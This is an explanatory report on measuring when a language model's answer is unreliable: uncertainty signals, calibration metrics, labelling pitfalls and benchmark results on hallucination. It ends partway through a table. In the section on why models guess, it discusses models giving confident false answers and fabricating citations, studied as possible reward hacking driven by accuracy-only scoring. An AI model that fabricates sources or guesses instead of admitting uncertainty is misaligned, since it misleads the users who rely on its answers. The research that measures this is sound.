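# Measuring when a language model's answer is unreliable: uncertainty signals, fact-checking and how they are combined

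## What an uncertainty signal has to detect

A large language model is a program that answers a question by continuing the text a few letters at a time. Its false answers are as fluent as its true ones, so the wording gives readers little warning of errors. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public legal tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. An uncertainty signal is a number, computed from the model or its output, that should rise when an answer is more likely to be wrong. How well it can work depends on how the model produces its words and what kind of error the signal has to detect.

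### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. While processing a text it holds, for each token and at each of its layers, a long list of numbers called a hidden state. From the last hidden state it computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

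Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1 the scores are unchanged. Lowering T concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The system draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens already written.

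Suppose a user asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and it answers "It opened in 1931". The user then asks the same question ten more times, and the model samples a new answer each time. Six answers give 1931, three give 1913 and one gives 1928. Suppose also that each year is a single token, that the scores are 1.79 for 1931, 1.10 for 1913 and 0 for 1928, and that every other token scores far lower. At temperature T = 1, the softmax gives these years probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching the proportions in the ten answers. The probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2.

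The 0.6 is the probability of a continuation. It may be close to or far from the chance that the bridge really opened in 1931, because the procedure does not look up any facts about the bridge. Finding out how close the two are requires a test against known answers.

### Four kinds of error

A hallucination is a statement by a model that lacks support in the evidence it should rest on, whether that evidence is a supplied document or the facts of the world. Researchers have not used the word consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers on hallucination from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The detection methods re-tested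 in the paper flagged hedged answers more often than confident false ones. Flagging hedged answers adds little, because an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" already carries a warning.

The bridge answers look like arbitrary guessing, where the model lacks the fact and the year it gives depends on random sampling. A persistent error recurs across samples. If a widely copied web page has the wrong year, for example, the model may give that year ten times out of ten, and the agreement between samples will look like knowledge.

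Researchers use the word "confabulation" for two different kinds of error. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to arbitrary answers that contradict one another between runs. Kim and colleagues apply it to questions that a model gets wrong, without hedging, under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", since the model evidently had access to the fact. Their full test used 30 paraphrases per question, though the labels stabilized after about ten.

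These two ways of dividing errors don't produce the same groups. If the bridge opened in 1913, three of the ten draws were right, and the error is a semantic illusion. If it opened in 1940 and no rewording produces that year, Kim and colleagues would call the error a confabulation, but the answers still disagree with one another, so a signal based on agreement could detect it. When every answer is wrong, comparing samples fails only if the answers are also the same.

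When a user asks what a supplied document says, the answer has to match the document, even if the document is wrong. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) describe a passage that dates the founding of Google to 2001. A model that answers 1998 gives the true date but fails the task, because the user asked what the passage contains. Researchers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text, and extrinsic if it contradicts knowledge that the model should have picked up in training. Across six open models, Hajji and colleagues found that methods based on repeated sampling detect extrinsic errors well but generally fail to detect intrinsic ones.

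An uncertainty signal also has to detect questions with a false premise. If a model is asked what year a bridge opened, but the bridge was never built, the model should reject the question, because any year it gives is wrong. A signal that only ranks candidate years by plausibility does not help with such questions.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the kind of error matters a great deal when choosing a signal. The study tested 46 signals on four tasks: answers grounded in a document, short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that do not exist. It then compared the rankings of signals between tasks, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model, average agreement between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, so a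 developer who picks the best signal for short factual questions has learned almost nothing about which one to use on document summaries. The three models were small and already old, so the individual rankings may not carry over to current systems. The dependence on the task probably does, since Hajji and colleagues also found it in a different and newer set of models.

### Lack of knowledge and questions with several right answers

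A model's answers can vary even when it doesn't lack information. If asked ten times to name a bridge in Paris, it may name six different ones, all correctly. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if it is inherent in the subject itself. Hajji and colleagues add a third category from earlier work, underspecification, for questions that leave out something the answer depends on.

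The bridge question could easily be ambiguous, for example if trains began to cross in 1913 and cars in 1931. The ten draws would still split six, three and one, but nine of them would be defensible. The counts alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the model lacks the fact. Giving the model evidence would help with a missing fact, but if the question is ambiguous, the model should ask the user to clarify.

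### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), gives the most discussed explanation of why models answer when they should abstain. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

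Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage at which developers fit a model to a huge body of text. Consider a different and seemingly easier job, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, where half the examples are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

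error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

The ratio in the middle is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the sorting threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. The result therefore depends mainly on the sorting error. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model cannot sort right dates from wrong ones when it has never seen them. In a simplified setting, the result gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. The opening date of a minor bridge, printed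 once in a local newspaper, is the same kind of fact.

The bound applies to pretrained models whose probabilities match their training text, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Later training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour, and in the second half of their argument they explain why it has not gone far enough.

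Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score of an answer becomes p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If p = 0.6 for the bridge question and t = 0.5, an error loses one point, the expected score is +0.2, and the model should answer. If t = 0.75, an error loses three points, the expected score is −0.6, and the model should abstain.

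Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, putting 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). As a safeguard, each model produced two answers, judged whether they were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would have placed the more reliable system lower. When each question came with a stated one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three models' scores as well. With stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

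That is good evidence that accuracy scoring punishes caution. Whether it also caused the models to guess is a separate, harder question. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this with 900 questions and preregistered predictions. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% in models with further training, and asking for citations sharply increased fabrication only in the models with further training. These results fit the incentive explanation, but Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The results could also arise because models trained to follow instructions supply sources when a user asks for them. Settling the question would require changing the reward during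 training and measuring the effect. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of models that write out their reasoning, also lists the claim that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis that needs randomized tests.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, must always produce a next token. They argue that it has no mechanism for withholding output and that its probabilities reflect which words occur together, not what is true. They conclude that only an outside check can help. Their own check tests each claim against a structured database and makes the model abstain when the claim fails, and they report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

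Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a token probability is not a probability of truth, but the rest of their argument goes too far. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training affects how often a model produces it. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, which answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three times in four. Token probabilities also can't be as uninformative as Ackermann and Emanuilov suppose, because signals built on them would then do no better than chance. On short factual questions, Agnimo and colleagues found that every family of signals did better than chance on average. The database experiment shows that an outside check works where a database covers the subject, which few people would dispute.

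Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects on commercial grounds that confidence thresholds would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. That may well slow their adoption, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's explanation of hallucinations is correct.

### How often current models give false answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures a model's knowledge separately from its behavior when it lacks the answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a false answer instead of declining to answer. According to the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), the rates in June 2026 were 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By November, on version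 1.1 of the benchmark, Voss reports 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

The gap is very large, but the change of version makes a direct comparison with June risky, and the gap is easy to misread. At a hallucination rate of 86%, a model that answers half of all questions correctly would give 43 false answers per hundred questions, so nearly half of the answers a user sees would be false. At a rate of 4.2%, if version 1.1 keeps the June definition, the same model would give about two false answers per hundred questions, or about 4% of the answers it gives.

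A high accuracy score gives little information about any of this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the same benchmark. That ranking counts right answers and doesn't measure how the models handle the questions they don't answer correctly.

Arbitrary errors occur on easy questions as well as hard ones. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Even for the strongest systems, one correct run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct.

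### What a signal can draw on

The uncertainty signals a developer can measure depend on their access to the model. Black-box signals need only the generated text, while white-box signals need token probabilities or internal states. Commercial providers may return token probabilities with each answer but rarely expose internal states, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model has access to both. Checking an answer against documents requires the documents but no access to the model's internals.

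| Access | What the signal uses | On the bridge question |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Agreement between sampled answers; confidence the model states in words | The split of six, three and one; a reply such as "fairly sure" |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token written, and of its rivals | The 0.6 on "1931" |
| Hidden states and attention weights | Distances in latent space (the space in which hidden states are points), or a small trained classifier | The numbers behind "1931" |
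| Outside evidence | Support in supplied or retrieved documents | Whether a local history gives 1931 |

Some methods cross these lines. Semantic entropy, for instance, samples several answers and in its standard form also uses their token probabilities.

Several rows use an entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model. This classifier takes two texts in order, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The bridge opened in 1913" contradicts "The bridge opened in 1931". "The bridge opened in May 1931" supports "The bridge opened in 1931", but the reverse is neutral because the year does not specify the month. Since order matters, a common test for whether two answers mean the same thing requires each to support the other.

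An entailment classifier can group sampled answers by meaning. It can put "1931" and "It was opened in 1931" in one group and "1913" in another, whereas a letter-by-letter comparison would treat all three as different. With a document as premise and an answer as hypothesis, the same classifier checks whether the document supports the answer. Agnimo and colleagues describe using an entailment model on single tokens, to judge whether the alternative tokens would have changed the claim's meaning or only its wording. In each case the model judges how two texts relate, so if a local history used as the premise has the year wrong, an answer that repeats the mistake will count as supported.

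## Testing whether a signal separates right answers from wrong ones

To test a signal, a developer needs questions with known answers, the model's answers, a label marking each of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the signal's score for each one. Several measures can summarize how well the scores match the labels. They inform different decisions, and a signal can do well on one and badly on another.

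### Five measures of one signal

Suppose the bridge question belongs to a test of 100 questions. The confidence signal is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the model's answer, which is 0.6 for "1931". For simplicity, suppose 50 of the model's answers have a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of these are right. The other 50 have a confidence of 0.9, and 40 are right. The model therefore gets 60 answers right and 40 wrong.

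AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. The test contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has lower confidence in 1,200 pairs, higher confidence in 200 and equal confidence in 1,000. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1. AUROC helps a developer choose between signals before setting a threshold.

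Once the system has to flag answers, the developer needs the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers caught when the system may flag at most, say, 10% of the right ones. Flagging every answer with a confidence of 0.6 catches 30 of the 40 wrong answers but also flags 20 of the 60 right ones (33%). Any stricter threshold flags nothing, so the detection rate at 10% is zero.

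Real signals can fail in the same way. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) tested lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share. On trivia questions answered by the open model Mistral-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.86 but caught none of the wrong answers at a 10% false-positive rate. A version of semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups, had an only slightly higher AUROC of 0.91 but caught 78% of the wrong answers at the same false-positive rate.

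Some systems withhold their least certain answers or pass them to a person. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much this improves the answers that remain. The developer rejects answers in order of uncertainty, records the average quality of the rest at every rejection rate from 0 to 1, and takes the area A under the resulting curve:

PRR = (A_signal − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

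The oracle is an ideal signal that rejects the worst answers first. In the example, the areas are 0.74 for the signal, 0.60 for random rejection and 0.91 for the oracle, which gives a PRR of 0.45. Rejecting the 50 least confident answers raises the accuracy of the remaining answers from 60% to 80%.

The last two measures treat the confidence as a probability, and lower values are better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Here ECE is 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.15. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.6 gives a squared error of 0.16 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

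### Good ranking with bad calibration

The model in the example is overconfident, and the developer can correct this by replacing 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.9 with 0.8.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | Which signal to develop further |
| Detection rate at 10% false positives | 0% | 0% | Whether a flag is usable within a limit on false alarms |
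| PRR | 0.45 | 0.45 | Whether withholding uncertain answers is worthwhile |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | Whether to show the number to users as a probability |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.20 | Which of several probability estimates to use |

The first three measures depend only on the order of the scores, which the correction does not change. A more extreme example shows that a signal can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a signal gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.37 and its Brier score is 0.36. A signal that gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24, although it does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The first signal is far more useful because a developer can recalibrate it, while recalibration cannot make the second one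 informative.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, describe how to convert uncertainty scores into confidence values using a separate set of labelled answers. Their simplest method groups the answers into bins by uncertainty score and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence value. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 is not enough, because it uses no information about which answers were right. However, binning can change the order of the answers and so affect the ranking measures.

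Calibration matters whenever a rule compares confidence with a fixed number. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.75. If its answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, it will give those answers when it should withhold them.

### When wrong answers are rare

A flag that catches 70% of wrong answers but also marks 10% of right ones can produce mostly false alarms when wrong answers are rare.

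| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 130 | 27% | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 280 | 75% | 90 of 720 (12.5%) |

The flag separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both rows, but in the first row nearly three out of four flagged answers are correct. As models improve, a larger share of flagged answers will be correct if the flag's detection and false-positive rates stay the same. The flag can still be useful, because only 1.7% of unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Whether this justifies the reviewing depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

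AUROC does not show this effect, because it compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how many there are of each. Agnimo and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of flags that are correct. A signal that gives every answer the same score gets an area equal to the share of wrong answers, so readers need to know that share to interpret the result.

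### Labels from word overlap

All of these measures depend on correct labels. People rarely read thousands of answers, so software usually assigns the labels, and many studies have used ROUGE-L. This method finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. It then calculates the sequence's share of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares, called the F1 score. Studies commonly count an answer as correct if its score is at least 0.3.

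If the reference is "1931", the answer "It opened in 1931" scores 0.4 and passes. "The bridge first opened to the public in May 1931" is just as correct, but it scores 0.18 and fails. If the reference is "It opened in 1931", the wrong answer "It opened in 1913" scores 0.75 and passes.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, asked people to check 200 answers from Mistral-7B. People agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE-L, compared with 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini, a language model that judged the answers against the references. Each method labelled 96% of the answers that people considered wrong as wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

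The signals' apparent quality changed with the labels. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own words low probabilities. For Mistral-7B on a set of real Google queries, its AUROC was 0.852 with labels from ROUGE-L and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. That is a 31% drop from the higher score, though Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide the difference by the lower one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

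Some scores rose slightly instead of falling. For Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, the average score over three datasets rose from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy. Overlap labels therefore distort comparisons between signals by inflating some signals' scores and not others'. The distortion shrank when the prompt contained five example answers, probably because the models then copied the short format of the references.

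### Errors that the signal and the labels share

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when bad labels matter most. Let a be the share of "right" labels that are correct and b the share of "wrong" labels that are correct. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the signal, their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

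If a signal's true AUROC is 0.8 and 90% of each kind of label is correct, the measured AUROC is 0.74. Random labelling errors pull every signal's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best signal should still rank first, given enough data.

The ranking becomes unreliable when the same property of an answer affects both its label and its score. Answer length is the clearest example. The probability of a whole answer falls with every token, because each one multiplies it by another number below 1, and the ROUGE-L score falls with every word that isn't in the reference. The long, correct answer about May 1931 therefore gets both a high uncertainty score and a "wrong" label, and the test counts it as a successfully detected error.

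Santilli and colleagues tested eight signals with seven ways of labelling answers right or wrong, on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone looked competitive when the labels were based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when language models supplied the labels. Four people each rated 450 answers, and the language models' labels agreed best with their ratings. The next best was a version of ROUGE-L that ignores the answer's length and checks only whether the answer contains the whole reference. A model could pass that check by listing several guesses, such as "1931, 1913 or 1928".

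A signal and the labels used to test it can share a metric as well as a dependence on length. In 2026, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli still took most of their labels from ROUGE-L, which their lexical similarity signal also uses. When they had a language model assign the labels instead, lexical similarity performed substantially worse, while several versions of semantic entropy performed slightly better.

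Language models judge answers better than word counts do, but they also make errors, and a signal can share those errors too. The risk is greatest when the same model produces the signal and judges the answers, but it could also arise when the judge and the signal both respond to writing style. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human ratings before using it on a new task. Another check is to repeat the comparison with a different judge. When Agnimo and colleagues switched from a Llama model to a Qwen model, the new judge found fewer errors in long answers, but their comparison of signals changed little.

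### When length really does predict errors

Answer length can predict errors for reasons other than bad labels. Using GPT-4o-mini's labels, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of ten sampled answers predicted Mistral-7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for perplexity and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Length ranked last in Santilli and colleagues' comparison, and the difference may come from the format of the answers. They told models to reply in one brief sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary, whereas the models that Janiak and colleagues tested often ignored instructions to be brief.

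The effect is stronger in RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents. People marked every unsupported passage in these texts. For answers by Llama-2-13B, Agnimo and colleagues found that counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 signals they tested, one based on attention weights, reached 0.69.

Part of the reason is that an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each sentence had an independent 3% chance of being unsupported, a five-sentence answer would have a 14% chance of counting as hallucinated, and a twenty-sentence answer 46%. In the data, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest.

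Among answers of similar length, the token count was barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. It identifies long answers as risky but gives almost no help in choosing between two of them. The probability of the whole answer remained informative within every length group for Mistral-7B, but it fell to around chance or below for both Llama models. Developers should therefore include length as a baseline and also test signals within groups of similar length.

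### Whether rankings carry over between tasks

The study by Agnimo and colleagues is the broadest test of whether a signal that works on one task will work on another. It covers four tasks and three models, giving twelve combinations. The document task is RAGTruth, and the other three tasks come from HalluLens, a benchmark with short and long factual questions based on Wikipedia and questions about invented things. Each task has about 2,000 test questions and a further 1,000 for the signals that need fitting.

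The study measures agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of signals that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between tasks, tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13, which means that two rankings agreed on only about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the same task on different models, tau averaged 0.71 for long factual answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for questions about invented things. A developer who changes models can therefore reuse some of an earlier ranking for factual questions, but it is safer to test again for other tasks or after a change of task.

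No signal was reliable everywhere, but two came closest to combining good average performance with a stable rank. One is based on whether the model's alternative tokens would have changed the meaning of a claim, and the other combines the probability of an answer with disagreement between samples. Both rank answers in much the same order as the plain probability of the answer, which takes far less computation. Signals failed more consistently than they succeeded, and those based on distance from typical training examples often ranked near the bottom.

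The study's main weakness is the models it tests. RAGTruth has human labels only for answers from the six models its creators used, so a newer model's answers would need new labels. Of these six, Agnimo and colleagues kept the three small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, and recovered their token probabilities by running the stored answers through them again. Unlike many current models, none of the three writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study therefore can't show how high a signal's AUROC would be on a current system.

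### Tests on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, which include mathematics, computer code and requests to use software tools. It uses somewhat newer models, mainly two small Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with some further tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All of these models are still far behind the strongest ones available today.

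Performance again depended on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83 on tool requests but only 0.64 on summaries. On the smallest Llama model, methods that use only text, methods that also use token probabilities and methods that read internal states all averaged about 0.66, so greater access to the model did not guarantee better detection. The methods that read internal states ranged widely, from 0.57 to 0.75. The strongest of them were classifiers trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, an advantage the untrained methods lacked.

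The details of a test can matter as much as the choice of signal. OpenHalDet reports an AUROC of 0.71 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, while Janiak and colleagues report 0.83, though both use Llama 3.1 8B as the model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Neither study isolates the cause of the gap, but their methods differ. OpenHalDet draws five samples per question instead of the ten used by Janiak and colleagues, and it leaves out refusals, which they count as hallucinations. Counting refusals this way may well raise the score, because Kim and colleagues found that detection methods respond more strongly to openly uncertain answers than to confident errors.

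OpenHalDet's individual scores also need caution. None of the AUROC values in its tables is below 0.5, although many are close to it and chance should have put some below. This suggests that the evaluation reversed any signal that ranked wrong answers as more reliable than right ones, which a developer could not do without knowing which answers were right. Some of the tests also appear to be very small. Every score for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, is a multiple of 1/128, as it would be if the test allowed only 64 possible pairings of a wrong answer with a right one. Even with 50 wrong answers among 1,000, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07, which is larger than many of the differences between signals that these studies report.

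## Reading confidence from token probabilities

The uncertainty signals that need the least computation come from the token probabilities a model already produces as it writes an answer. They require no second answer or outside evidence, but it is hard to combine these probabilities into a score that responds to a doubtful fact rather than to the words around it.

### From token probabilities to one score

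Suppose the model writes "It opened in 1931" as five tokens: "It", "opened", "in", a space and "1931". Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.80, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. In the formulas below, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the answer, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of all the candidate tokens at a single position, from most to least likely. For the year, these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

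| Signal | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.41 |
| Length-normalised probability (geometric mean) | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.84 |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pₜ) | 1.20 |
| Lowest token probability | min pₜ | 0.60 |
| Token entropy | −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ | 0.90 at the year |
| Margin between the top two candidates | q₁ − q₂ | 0.30 at the year |

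Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two always rank answers in the same order. Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 1.10 when three candidates are equally likely. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the system draws. If the system had drawn 1928, the token probability would have been 0.10, but the entropy would still have been 0.90.

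The geometric mean obscures the uncertainty about the year: it is 0.84 because four of the five tokens were nearly certain, even though the model assigned 40% of the probability to other years. Padding the answer with ten more tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, would raise the geometric mean to 0.91 and lower the sequence probability to 0.24, although the probabilities for the bridge's year would not change.

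The lowest token probability stays at 0.60 in the padded answer, but it doesn't show which token is uncertain. If "opened" had a probability of 0.60 and the year 0.80, the first four signals in the table would be the same as before, even though the model would be surer of the year and less sure of the verb. A developer can use entropy and margin to tell these cases apart, but only if they know which token carries the fact.

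### Separating the fact from the wording

A model can split its probability between several words for reasons unrelated to truth. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three. The model may be undecided about which claim to make next, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study. It may be undecided about wording, such as "art" or "painting". Or it may be undecided about the fact, such as whether the person studied painting or sculpture. Only this last kind of uncertainty suggests an error, and their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to isolate it:

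CCP = (probability of candidates with the same meaning) / (probability of candidates with the same or a contradictory meaning)

To compute CCP, a program replaces each word the model wrote with each of the ten most likely candidates for that position, one at a time. An entailment model then compares each new version with the original. If the new version entails the original, the candidate counts as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate counts as a conflicting value for the same fact. If the result is neutral, the program leaves the candidate out, on the assumption that it would have started a different claim. Function words such as "in" automatically get a CCP of 1. A claim's CCP is the product of the CCPs of its words.

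The method works on whole words, so in the bridge example the space and the year count as one word. Suppose the 0.05 probability that did not go to the space went to "May". The word probabilities are then 0.57 for 1931, 0.285 for 1913, 0.095 for 1928 and 0.05 for May. "It opened in May" neither supports nor contradicts "It opened in 1931", so May is excluded and the CCP is 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60. If the only alternative to "opened" was "was", that word gets a CCP of 1, because "It was" is also neutral. The whole claim therefore scores 0.60 instead of 0.41. In the variant where the verb is less certain and the year more certain, the claim scores 0.80, so CCP separates two answers that the simpler scores could not.

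Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people, using the automatic checker FactScore to compare each claim with Wikipedia. CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.71 for Jais 13B, compared with 0.59 and 0.64 for the plain probability of the claim. The gain was smaller for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 0.54 to 0.58, possibly because OpenAI's API then returned only five candidate tokens at each position. An AUROC of 0.66 means that, given one true and one false claim, CCP still rates the false one as more reliable about a third of the time.

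On 100 claims that people had checked, CCP scored 0.78 and FactScore scored 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues take this as evidence that a signal from inside the model can compete with a checker that uses Wikipedia. But with so few claims, most of them true, the 0.06 gap could easily be due to chance.

The time CCP adds to text generation depends heavily on the set-up. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an increase of 3% to 8%, while Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) measured 46% on a graphics processor and up to 369% without one. Their paper, *Kernel Token Contradiction*, replaces CCP's entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens that often appear beside the same neighbours, such as "499" and "699" in a price, can stand in for each other and so probably contradict each other. The new score is high only when the language model splits its probability between contradictory candidates.

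This method added 5.6% to generation time without a graphics processor. Across 16 models and four languages, CCP had the best overall AUROC, but the newer method did better when a system flagged only the most suspicious claims. Until a fifth of the false claims had been caught, 78% of its flags were correct on average, compared with 69% for CCP. This accuracy probably matters more than overall AUROC for a product that underlines a few doubtful claims in a long answer.

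### Finding the wrong part of a longer text

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether token scores can pinpoint an error. Its dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 short units such as "March 9, 1941". About 15% of the units are false. The results below use token probabilities from Llama 3 8B.

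| Signal | AUROC | Share of flags that are correct | Share of false units caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
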